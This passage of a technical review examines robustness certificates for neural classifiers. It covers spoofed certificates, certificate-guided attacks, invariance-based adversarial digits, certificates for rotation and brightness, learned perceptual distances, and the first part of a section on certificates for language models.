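| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
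| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average radii than the natural ones at every noise level. The paper's summary extends this to all its models, but on ImageNet the radii were almost equal at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller for attacked images at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet attack was also weaker because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to limit computation. A full search might have found larger radii.

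Adversarial training did not remove the problem. Salman and colleagues trained a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, which raised the average certified radius for natural images to 0.60 at σ = 0.50. The attacked images still had a larger average radius, 0.65.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with ℓ∞ certificates from CROWN-IBP, a method that tracks the possible range of every value through the network. For the larger CIFAR-10 models at radius 2/255, an average of 50.2% of attacked images received a wrong answer with a certificate. Only 46.1% of natural images received a correct answer with a certificate. At 8/255, the figures were 32.7% and 28.8%. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which doesn't match its own table.)

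These certificates are true, although the paper calls them "spoofed". Every image within the stated radius of the attacked image gets the same wrong answer, and the original lies outside that radius. Because certified regions with different answers cannot overlap, an original CIFAR-10 image and its attacked version with the average radii at σ = 0.50 must be at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart. Brightening every pixel by little more than five levels moves an image that far, so the two can still look very similar.

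### Why the argument extends to 1-Lipschitz networks

Ghiasi and colleagues did not test 1-Lipschitz networks, but the margin theorem does not rule out the same outcome in those networks. The theorem certifies wrong answers as well as right ones, whether or not someone has altered the image.

The Lipschitz bound sets a minimum length for the attack. Suppose the right class leads by 0.20 and the attacker wants a wrong class to lead by 0.20. The gap between the two scores has to change by 0.40, which takes a perturbation of length at least 0.40/√2, or 0.283. In a 224 by 224 image, changing every value by a fifth of a grey level exceeds that length. Margins would have to be many times larger for this minimum to rule out changes that people overlook.

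The Shadow Attack worked against smoothing certificates, which Brau and colleagues derive from the same theorem, so it has already worked against a Lipschitz certificate. The attacker's objective would be easier to compute for a 1-Lipschitz network, which gives its exact margin in one pass, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies of each image.

The theorem leaves open whether a particular 1-Lipschitz network gives some natural-looking images large margins for wrong classes. A network that ignores smooth shading, as f ignores uniform darkening, would resist this attack. Only tests on trained networks could show how often the attack works.

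### What a certificate reveals about an incoming image

Defenders of certificates reply that a certificate covers only changes within its stated radius, and that it remains true under all these attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues agree, but they object to using a certificate as evidence that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image.

A certificate for the image that arrives can show that an attacker did not change the model's answer, but only if there is a real limit on how far the attacker can move the image. Suppose that limit is ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε. The original then lies inside the certified region and gets the same answer, so the attacker cannot have changed it, although the model may still have been wrong about the original. If the attacker can also brighten, recolour or rotate the image, the original may lie outside the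 region and may have received a different answer.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* builds a detector from the valid part of this reasoning. If an attack of length at most ε changes a 1-Lipschitz network's answer, the new answer's margin is at most √2 · ε. For ε = 36/255, rejecting every image with a margin of 0.20 or less therefore catches every such attack. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment with a 1-Lipschitz network, the detector caught all successful attacks of length at most ε.

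But the detector also raises false alarms. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and ε = 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2%.

The paper makes no claim about attackers who exceed the declared ℓ2 budget. A semantic attack that produces a large margin, as the Shadow Attack is designed to do, would pass the detector as a clean image. One of the paper's motivating examples, a sticker on a stop sign, can be far outside this budget. If a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 17.

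Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate is only a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. If the image is clean, that input may be an adversarial example. If the image has been attacked, it may be the clean original or an image with another wrong answer. They conclude that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

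This conclusion is too strong where a limit on the attacker really holds, because the prediction is then constant, as the paper accepts. But a deployed system can rarely enforce such a limit, and the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ threat models are unlikely to include rotations and translations. The paper warns that people who hear that a model is "certified" may see no need for other security measures. If they accept certified images without further checks, some of those images may have been attacked.

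### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help an attacker find short perturbations. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses them in two stages. While the model still gives the original answer, no input within the certified radius can be adversarial, so the attack steps beyond it. Once the answer has changed, every input within the certified radius around the new input is also adversarial, so the attack can move back towards the original by almost that radius. It can repeat this step to shorten the perturbation further.

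On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median ℓ2 length of 0.83. A standard gradient attack succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92, and took about four times as long. On ImageNet, the new attack had a median of 1.14, compared with 2.05 for the gradient attack, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the ImageNet difference may come from the new attack succeeding mainly on easier images.

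None of these results contradicts a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the successful perturbations were typically about 56% larger than the certified radius. The attack searches for adversarial images with a certified radius above zero, so a user who rejects only uncertified images would accept the images it finds.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class and keeping the certificates and class probabilities secret. They tested smoothing and a method based on ranges of values, but not Lipschitz certificates, which they expect to carry the same risk. For a 1-Lipschitz network with ℓ2 certificates, hiding the radius while publishing the scores would not help, because anyone can recover the radius by dividing the margin by √2. Secrecy only hinders attackers without access to the model, since an attacker who has the weights can compute both the scores and the radius.

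## Can a model be stable where it should change its answer?

A robustness certificate can cover changes that should alter the model's answer. If a small change turns one digit into another, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong, and a certificate that covers the change guarantees this mistake. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an input an invariance-based adversarial example when its true label, as people judge it, has changed but the model's answer has not. This is the reverse of a semantic attack, which preserves the meaning and changes the answer.

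*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls it over-robustness when a model keeps its answer after a change that alters the true label. A constant classifier is the extreme case, because it keeps its answer after every such change.

### Two digits inside one certificate

Suppose we draw digits on a grid three pixels wide and five pixels high, with ink at 1 and background at 0. An 8 fills every pixel except the middle ones in the second and fourth rows. Erasing the centre pixel turns the 8 into a 0, so the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is 1.

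If a 1-Lipschitz classifier labels the 8 correctly with a margin of 1.70, its certified radius is 1.70/√2, or about 1.20. The 0 is inside that radius, so the classifier must label it an 8 too. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees an error on the 0, which lies closer to the 8 than the decision boundary does.

### A limit on pairs of certificates

Certified regions with different answers cannot overlap, so if a classifier is right about two inputs with different true labels, their certified radii add up to at most the distance between the inputs. For the 8 and the 0, if the two radii are equal, each can be at most 0.5.

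*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates an upper limit on certified accuracy for four datasets, including CIFAR-10. The limit falls steadily as the radius grows, under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

### Altering digits until people relabel them

Jacobsen and colleagues made invariance-based examples from MNIST digits. The same five researchers extended the work a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

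One of their methods changes as few pixels as possible. To alter an 8, it rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then picks the result, perhaps a 3, that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. The method marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters and tries changing each combination of clusters. An image generator scores the candidates by how much they resemble real digits of the new class. Successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels.

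A second method moves each pixel towards the corresponding pixel of a chosen target digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

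| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may be too high. Jacobsen and colleagues report them in their table, but their text reports 48 and 14 successes out of 100. For the few-pixel method, people kept the old label on 34 images and reached no agreement on 18, which leaves 48 successes. The higher figures may include images where the most common answer was new but fell short of 70% agreement.

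### How often models agree with people

The researchers then tested models on the successfully altered digits. The table shows how often each model gave the new label people had chosen.

| Model | Few pixels | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ∞ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.49 without effect, so someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding mid-grey strokes, and the model's answer would not change. Measured against the original images' labels, the model has an empirical robust accuracy of 60% at radius 0.4.

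The comparison with the ordinary network is less reliable. Jacobsen and colleagues report only 54% and 0% for their ordinary baseline in the first two columns, which would make robust models no worse than ordinary ones at 0.3. The sample is also small, since 33% of 21 digits is seven images. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks they trained against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size, up to 0.4. Networks trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

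They also tested a certified network, trained with the range-tracking method CROWN-IBP, whose certified accuracy is 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Across all 100 digits altered automatically within that radius, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. People had relabelled 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand, so the network agreed with them about as often as one that never changes its answer.

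The 87% figure is correct for the old labels. But if the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, 88% of test digits have an image of another digit within 0.4. At least 75% of test digits (87 + 88 − 100) would then have such an image inside their certified region, and the network would provably misclassify it.

### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the dataset has few images halfway between two digits. A model can therefore do well on the test set by relying on a feature that is stable but doesn't define the digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

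They illustrate this with a simple example in which x₁ is either 0.5 or −0.5 and its sign determines the true label. A second feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is almost always right on those data, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can alter its answer. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can flip the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same.

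Training on rotated and shifted digits makes x₂-like shortcuts less reliable. In the experiments, this training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large ℓ∞ changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, every image can have a certified radius of r without violating the limit on pairs of certificates. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. They excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets.

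| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to any move shorter than r. One such classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class, then picks the class with the smallest distance. Each distance is 1-Lipschitz because moving the input changes it by no more than the length of the move. At a picture of a cat, the distance to "cat" is 0 and every other distance is at least 2r. After a move shorter than r, the distance to "cat" is still below r and the others are above r, so the answer is still "cat".

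The proof doesn't show how to learn such a classifier. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, it reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at radius 0.031. Their best network trained without those images reached 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise argues that the existence of a fully robust classifier does not mean that it can be learned from data.

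These findings are consistent with the altered digits because Yang and colleagues compare images already in a dataset, while Tramèr and colleagues construct new images between them. At radius 0.3, the MNIST classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be correct and certified on every given image, because 2 × 0.3 is less than 0.737. Yet people relabelled about a fifth of the digits that the automated method altered by at most 0.3. The classifier in the proof would give all of those digits their old labels. Robust accuracy would count these answers as correct, because it compares every answer in the region with the label at its centre.

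At radius 0.4, correctness and certification conflict even on the given images. The closest MNIST pair with different labels is 0.737 apart, which is less than 2 × 0.4, so no classifier can be correct and certified at that radius on both images.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than all possible images, and expect close images of different classes to be rare. This is a reasonable basis for predicting accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it is weaker protection against an attacker, who can construct the rare images. The altered digits are not evidence against the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, because the smallest ℓ∞ limit in the human study was 0.3.

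### Do attacked photographs keep their labels?

The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether photographs keep their labels at that radius. The paper's best network had an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

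The researchers judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most labellers made the same mistake as the network. Some of these images clearly showed the wrong animal. The network had changed its answer just as the labellers had, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

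About 2.8% of the 10,000 test images therefore have a neighbour within 8/255 that most of these people assigned to another class. If a model classifies such an image correctly with a certified radius of 8/255, it must give the neighbour the same class as the original image, contrary to most people's answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network did. Without the invalid images, the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, and the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimates for people are based on three participants who knew the dataset well. The participants also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

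*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows two images that people also see differently after attacks within 8/255. A house comes to look like a road, and a sea like a mountain. Two examples don't show how common this is. By contrast, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns with over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while most models' accuracy often fell sharply. The patterns are easy to see but leave the object recognisable, so the models' wrong answers there are real errors.

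Models can also keep an answer after an image is no longer recognisable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for changes of at least a given length that preserve the model's answer. At an ℓ2 length of about 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave every image its original label with almost full confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5%. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked network. These changes are far larger than current certificates cover, and ordinary networks made the same mistake, so excessive stability is not specific to certified models.

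### When a larger radius is worse

For a correctly classified image, a larger certified radius rules out more errors until it reaches the distance to the nearest input with a different true label. A radius larger than that guarantees an error on that input. The distance varies between images, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others. Training every image towards the same large radius can therefore be right for some images and wrong for others.

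The certificates of current 1-Lipschitz networks are probably too small for this problem to matter much. The few-pixel method typically changes 25 pixels by more than 0.5 each, a change with an ℓ2 length above 2.5. The network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained on images of the same size had a median certified radius of 1.02. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in LipNeXt's published results, 108/255. Shorter changes that alter the label may exist, but these studies did not look for them in ℓ2.

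Choosing a separate radius for each image would not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One adds random noise that people can't see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. An ℓ2 certificate for the photograph covers either both changes or neither, so no radius can guarantee the same answer under the noise while allowing a different answer for the pineapple.

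## Can the distance be chosen so that the guarantee covers meaning?

A different distance lets a certificate cover some large changes that preserve meaning, but only those that someone has listed or that a model has learned to treat as small. The margin theorem holds for any distance d, whether it compares pixels, angles or internal features. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any set of inputs with a distance, and the proof uses only the Lipschitz inequality. If replacing x with x′ moves the list of scores by at most L · d(x, x′), the answer stays the same whenever d(x, x′) < M/(L√2).

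### The ideal distance would already solve the task

For the guarantee to cover meaning, the distance should place any two pictures of cats closer to each other than either is to a picture of a dog. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the true labels, and prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This is because a classifier with such a distance needs to store only one labelled picture of each class. A new picture of a cat is closer to the stored cat than to any other stored picture, so copying the label of the closest one is always right.

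Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others. But anyone who could compute that distance would not need a certificate.

Researchers therefore use distances that capture only part of the meaning. Some certify robustness to specific transformations, such as rotation. Others train a network to judge similarity as people do, or compare a model's internal representations of the inputs.

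### Certifying a range of angles

A rotation can change every pixel, but it has only one parameter, its angle. A certificate can therefore state a range of angles, such as −10° to 10°, instead of a pixel radius. Testing many angles is not enough, because the model might fail at an angle in between. (Shifts by whole pixels are easier, since a program can try them all.)

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers the gaps with a Lipschitz bound on how each pixel changes with the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

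1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles. For each pixel, draw a straight line just below the sampled values and another just above them.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. Move the lines apart until they enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

Suppose the range is 1° wide. At its midpoint, a pixel's value is 0.02 above the lower line, and this gap can change by at most 0.10 per degree. Every angle is within 0.5° of the midpoint, so the gap is at least 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 everywhere. Lowering the line by 0.03 therefore makes it a valid lower bound. Splitting the range into ten equal parts would reduce the 0.05 deduction to 0.005.

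The lines enclose every rotated version of the image, along with many images that aren't rotations. A verifier then bounds the network's scores over the enclosed set. If the right class scores highest everywhere in that set, the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range.

Semantify-NN (Mohapatra et al., 2020) expresses the transformation as extra network layers so that existing verifiers can handle it. According to Cohen and colleagues, Semantify-NN bounds each operation separately, including the sines and cosines, which often gives looser bounds than DeepG, which treats the rotation as a whole.

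Cohen and colleagues' method, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels at once. They tested both methods on 100 CIFAR-10 images with rotations of up to 10° either way. The network classified 74% of the unrotated images correctly, and both methods certified 65%. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for DeepG on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network with no special training for rotation.

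*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the pixel values more tightly by using bent lines instead of straight ones. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, it certifies 91% of images with ranges 6° wide, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But in this test, using more, narrower ranges with simpler bounds worked better. With ranges 1° wide, Super-DeepG certifies 98% of images and takes 0.4 seconds per image instead of 28.3.

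### A brightness certificate, step by step

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing to specific transformations. For brightness, the classifier adds the same random amount to every pixel of an image, classifies the result, and repeats this many times with new random amounts to find the most common answer. Ordinary smoothing draws separate noise for each pixel.

Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. If an attacker first brightens the image by b, the total change in each copy is therefore b plus the random amount. The attack only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to b. If the curve has standard deviation τ, the formula for ordinary smoothing applies with b in place of the pixel distance, and the answer cannot change while

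|b| < (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Suppose τ = 0.4 and 90% of the copies get the answer "cat". Treating the other 10% as one rival class gives a radius of 0.4 · Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.51. The certificate covers brightening or darkening by up to about half the range from black to white. Even a shift of 0.4 in a 224 by 224 pixel image has an ℓ2 length of about 155, far beyond the ℓ2 radius of 1 at which researchers usually compare ImageNet classifiers.

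The certificate assumes that pixel values can go above 1 or below 0. In an ordinary image file, brightening cuts values off at white, and darkening the picture again doesn't restore them. The argument about adding amounts then fails, so the certificate doesn't cover a brightened photograph in which some pixels have reached white.

### A rotation certificate and its interpolation error

Rotating an image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the software computes its value by averaging neighbouring pixels, and two rotations average twice. Because of this interpolation error, the brightness argument doesn't work for rotation.

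Li and colleagues instead cover the range of angles with ordinary ℓ2 certificates. They rotate the image by many closely spaced angles and use pixel noise to compute a certified radius around each of these samples. They also bound the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sample. If the classifier gives the same answer for all the samples and every radius exceeds that bound, each rotated image lies inside some certified region, so the answer is the same at every angle in the range.

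They bound the distance by measuring it at a second, much finer set of angles and using a Lipschitz constant to limit how much it can change between them. Suppose the squared distance to the nearest sample is at most 0.040 at the fine angles, which are 0.001° apart, and can change by at most 5 per degree. Every angle is within 0.0005° of a fine one, so the squared distance is at most 0.0425 everywhere. The distance is therefore at most about 0.206, and a certified radius of 0.21 at every sample is enough.

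This covering argument works with any ℓ2 certificate, so a 1-Lipschitz network could also supply the radii. It would need one pass per sampled angle, whereas Li and colleagues use up to 10,000 noisy copies. Certifying one ImageNet image takes them roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. But if the 1-Lipschitz network's radii were small, it would need more closely spaced samples.

The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary network under attack, both on 500 test images. In the last row, the shift is at most 10 pixels and the brightness and contrast changes are at most 20%.

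| Change | Dataset | TSS, certified | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | ImageNet | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 21.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | ImageNet | 32.8% | 4.0% |

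For brightness, obtaining the proof lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images only a little from the ordinary network's 74.4%. For rotation, accuracy on unaltered images drops further, to 46.2%. Under attack, the smoothed rotation model is 37.8% accurate, barely better than the ordinary network's 37.0%. Its advantage is the proof that no rotation in the range can lower its accuracy below 30.4%.

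On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report that DeepG certifies 62.5% of images for rotations of up to 10° but only 10.6% for rotations of up to 30°. They report at most 49.4% for Semantify-NN over the wider range. DeepG's figure there may be low partly because they limited it to 1,000 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing because they want certainty for aircraft systems, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

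### Combined changes and real scenes

Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and brightened. Covering combinations takes more work because the verifier must check every combination of ranges. Cohen and colleagues divide horizontal and vertical shifts of up to one pixel into ranges of 0.2. Each direction has 10 ranges, so there are 100 combinations. A third parameter with 10 ranges would raise this to 1,000.

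Some combinations avoid this growth. Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together follow a simple rule when repeated, so Li and colleagues certify the combination with one formula. They also combine rotation with brightness, and scaling with brightness, but report no certificate for rotation and scaling together.

These certificates also describe edits that software makes to an existing photograph. Tilting the camera produces a new photograph, with different sensor noise and pixels that are not averages of the old ones. Li and colleagues allow for imprecise transformations by adding an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05 to some of their combinations. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of 0.05 shifts each pixel value by only about a thirtieth of a grey level.

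Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, transform the scene itself, for driving systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In a driving simulator, they rotate the car in front or change its distance, and certify that the system still detects it. As in TSS, they sample a grid of angles or distances and use smoothing to cover the values in between, with a different noise level for each sensor.

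Their threat model treats the transformation as a black box, so they have no formula for deriving a Lipschitz constant for the gaps. Instead, they assume that within each small cell of the grid, the sensor readings differ most at the cell's extreme points. The certificates depend on this assumption, which they tested by experiment but did not prove. At best, they certified detection under rotation in 100% of tests and a sufficiently accurate position in 53.23%.

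### Learning a distance from people

Researchers can train a network to measure how similar two images look, instead of listing transformations. DreamSim, a leading example, turns each image into a list of features and compares the lists. Its training data record which of two variations of a reference image people judged more similar to the reference. DreamSim's scores match people's choices in 96.2% of test cases.

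*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that small pixel changes can make the DreamSim distance disagree with human judgments. Under attacks on the reference image of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, DreamSim matched human judgments in only 46.3% of cases. At length 2, the match fell to 0.9%, although the attacked images still looked the same as the originals.

LipSim is a 1-Lipschitz network trained to imitate DreamSim's features. It scales its own features to length 1 and chooses between two variations of a reference image by comparing their distances from the reference. Moving the reference by δ moves its features by at most ‖δ‖₂, so the difference between the two distances changes by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the variations' features. The certified radius is therefore the original difference divided by the distance between the variations' features. If the difference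 is 0.10 and the variations' features are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.2.

The version trained for the largest margins agrees with people in 82.9% of cases. Its choice is correct and certified in 66.4% of cases at radius 36/255, in 44.9% at 72/255 and in 23.5% at 108/255. Another version agrees with people slightly more often without an attack, in 85.6% of cases, but its choice is correct and certified in only 11.2% at 108/255. That radius is about 0.42, and an attack with a larger budget of 0.5 still left this version's agreement at 82.9%. Much of the gap between 11.2% and 82.9% probably comes from loose certificates, though a better attack might narrow it.

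These radii still measure pixel changes. LipSim guarantees that a small pixel change cannot alter the learned distance much. A guarantee about meaning would have to state that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within some learned distance of the original. One could try to build such a classifier by adding a head with a known Lipschitz constant to LipSim's features. Its certificate would cover a recoloured photograph if the photograph's features stayed close enough to the original's. Ghazanfari and colleagues test similarity judgements and image search rather than such a classifier, so how often the certificate would cover recoloured photographs is an open question.

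The Lipschitz constraint also doesn't prevent feature collapse, so the distance between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog could be almost 0. A certificate in that distance could then guarantee the same answer for both.

### Measuring distance inside the model

In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) measure distance between a model's internal representations at a chosen layer. This works even for inputs such as text, which have no natural distance. They replace class scores with the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

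Knowledge continuity is based on the difference in loss between two labelled examples, divided by the distance between their representations. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9 and the representations are 0.5 apart, the quotient is 1.6. A model is "ε-knowledge continuous" if the average quotient over random pairs is below ε, whereas a Lipschitz constant bounds the quotient for every pair.

Suppose ε = 0.2. Any pair with representations less than 0.1 apart and losses more than 0.5 apart has a quotient above 5, so fewer than 4% of random pairs can meet both conditions. But if only 5% of all pairs have representations that close, most of those close pairs may still have losses more than 0.5 apart. The paper's theorem therefore bounds the probability that a random example near a chosen reference set has a very different loss. It does this by dividing by a lower bound on how many examples lie near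 that set.

This bound doesn't limit an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately. A rare input can have a very different loss from its neighbours without noticeably raising the average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect against attacks that use inputs unlike the data.

A radius in representation space also doesn't show which inputs map inside it. Changing one word or a few pixels might move the representation far outside the radius, unless the layers before it have a known Lipschitz constant. Much of the region within the radius may also be what the paper calls "dead space", which no input can reach. Sun and colleagues warn that their certificates may not be directly informative without a way to map representations back to inputs.

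The value of ε also depends on the scale of the representation. Rescaling the representation can make ε, like a Lipschitz constant, as small as desired, but this adds no robustness if the next layer undoes the rescaling.

Knowledge continuity may still be useful in training. In an experiment, the language model GPT-2 trained with a penalty on the average quotient kept 87.8% accuracy on film reviews under a word-substitution attack, compared with 63.9% without the penalty. Across seven language models, the average quotient explained 35% of the variation in attack success, but with so few models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

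### Checking the chosen distance

A certificate can be mathematically correct even if its distance matches meaning badly, so researchers have to check the distance separately. They can ask people to judge sample pairs and measure how often the distance matches those judgments on average. DreamSim's agreement was 96.2% on this test but fell below 1% on pairs chosen by an attacker. Researchers can't ask people about every possible pair, and by Tramèr and colleagues' result, a distance that was right about all pairs would amount to a perfect classifier.

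Named transformations, such as rotation, are easier to check because a person can look at examples across the whole range. The right range depends on the task. Rotating a 6 by 180° produces a 9, and rotating an "ahead only" arrow by 90° changes the instruction to drivers.

Defenders of this approach can reply that a well-defined task needs only a limited list of variations. Road signs have a fixed set of designs, the camera's mounting limits its tilt, and engineers can measure the range of lighting. Certificates for those ranges might cover most of the variation in the images a sign reader has to classify. Cohen and colleagues have a similar task in mind, detecting a runway as an aircraft lands, but their current method handles only classification, and they leave object detection to future work.

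Training a model to resist certain image changes may also help it resist others. Li and colleagues trained a model to resist blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, then tested it on images with about 20 kinds of severe corruption, such as fog and snow. On CIFAR-10 it reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet accuracy rose only from 18.3% to 21.9%, while AugMix, a training method without certificates, reached 25.7%.

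A limited list of changes is easiest to justify when the changes are accidental. An attacker can look for a change that isn't on the list, such as a sticker on the sign, which certificates for tilt and lighting don't cover.

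## What does a contraction guarantee for text and language models?

In a language model, a contraction limits how far the output can move when the numbers that represent a text (its embeddings) change slightly. Turning that limit into a guarantee about wording is much harder, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, a paraphrase can replace every word, and the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Published certificates cover tiny changes to the embeddings, a few replaced words, or only a model's last layer.

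### From words to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. A Lipschitz bound applies to changes in these numbers. Someone who types text can change them only by swapping one token for another, whose embedding is some fixed distance away, so they can't make arbitrarily small changes.

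Suppose the embedding of each token in a sentence differs from that of every other token by at least 0.3 in some coordinate. An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.1 per token then covers no other text of the same length. The certificate is valid, but it would also be valid for a classifier that misclassifies all other sentences. It only protects against an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly.

The number of changed words does not reliably measure how much the meaning has changed. "The payment is safe" and "The payment is not safe" differ by one word, while "You can trust this transfer" shares no words with the first sentence. Any radius around the first sentence that is large enough to include this paraphrase therefore also includes the negation.

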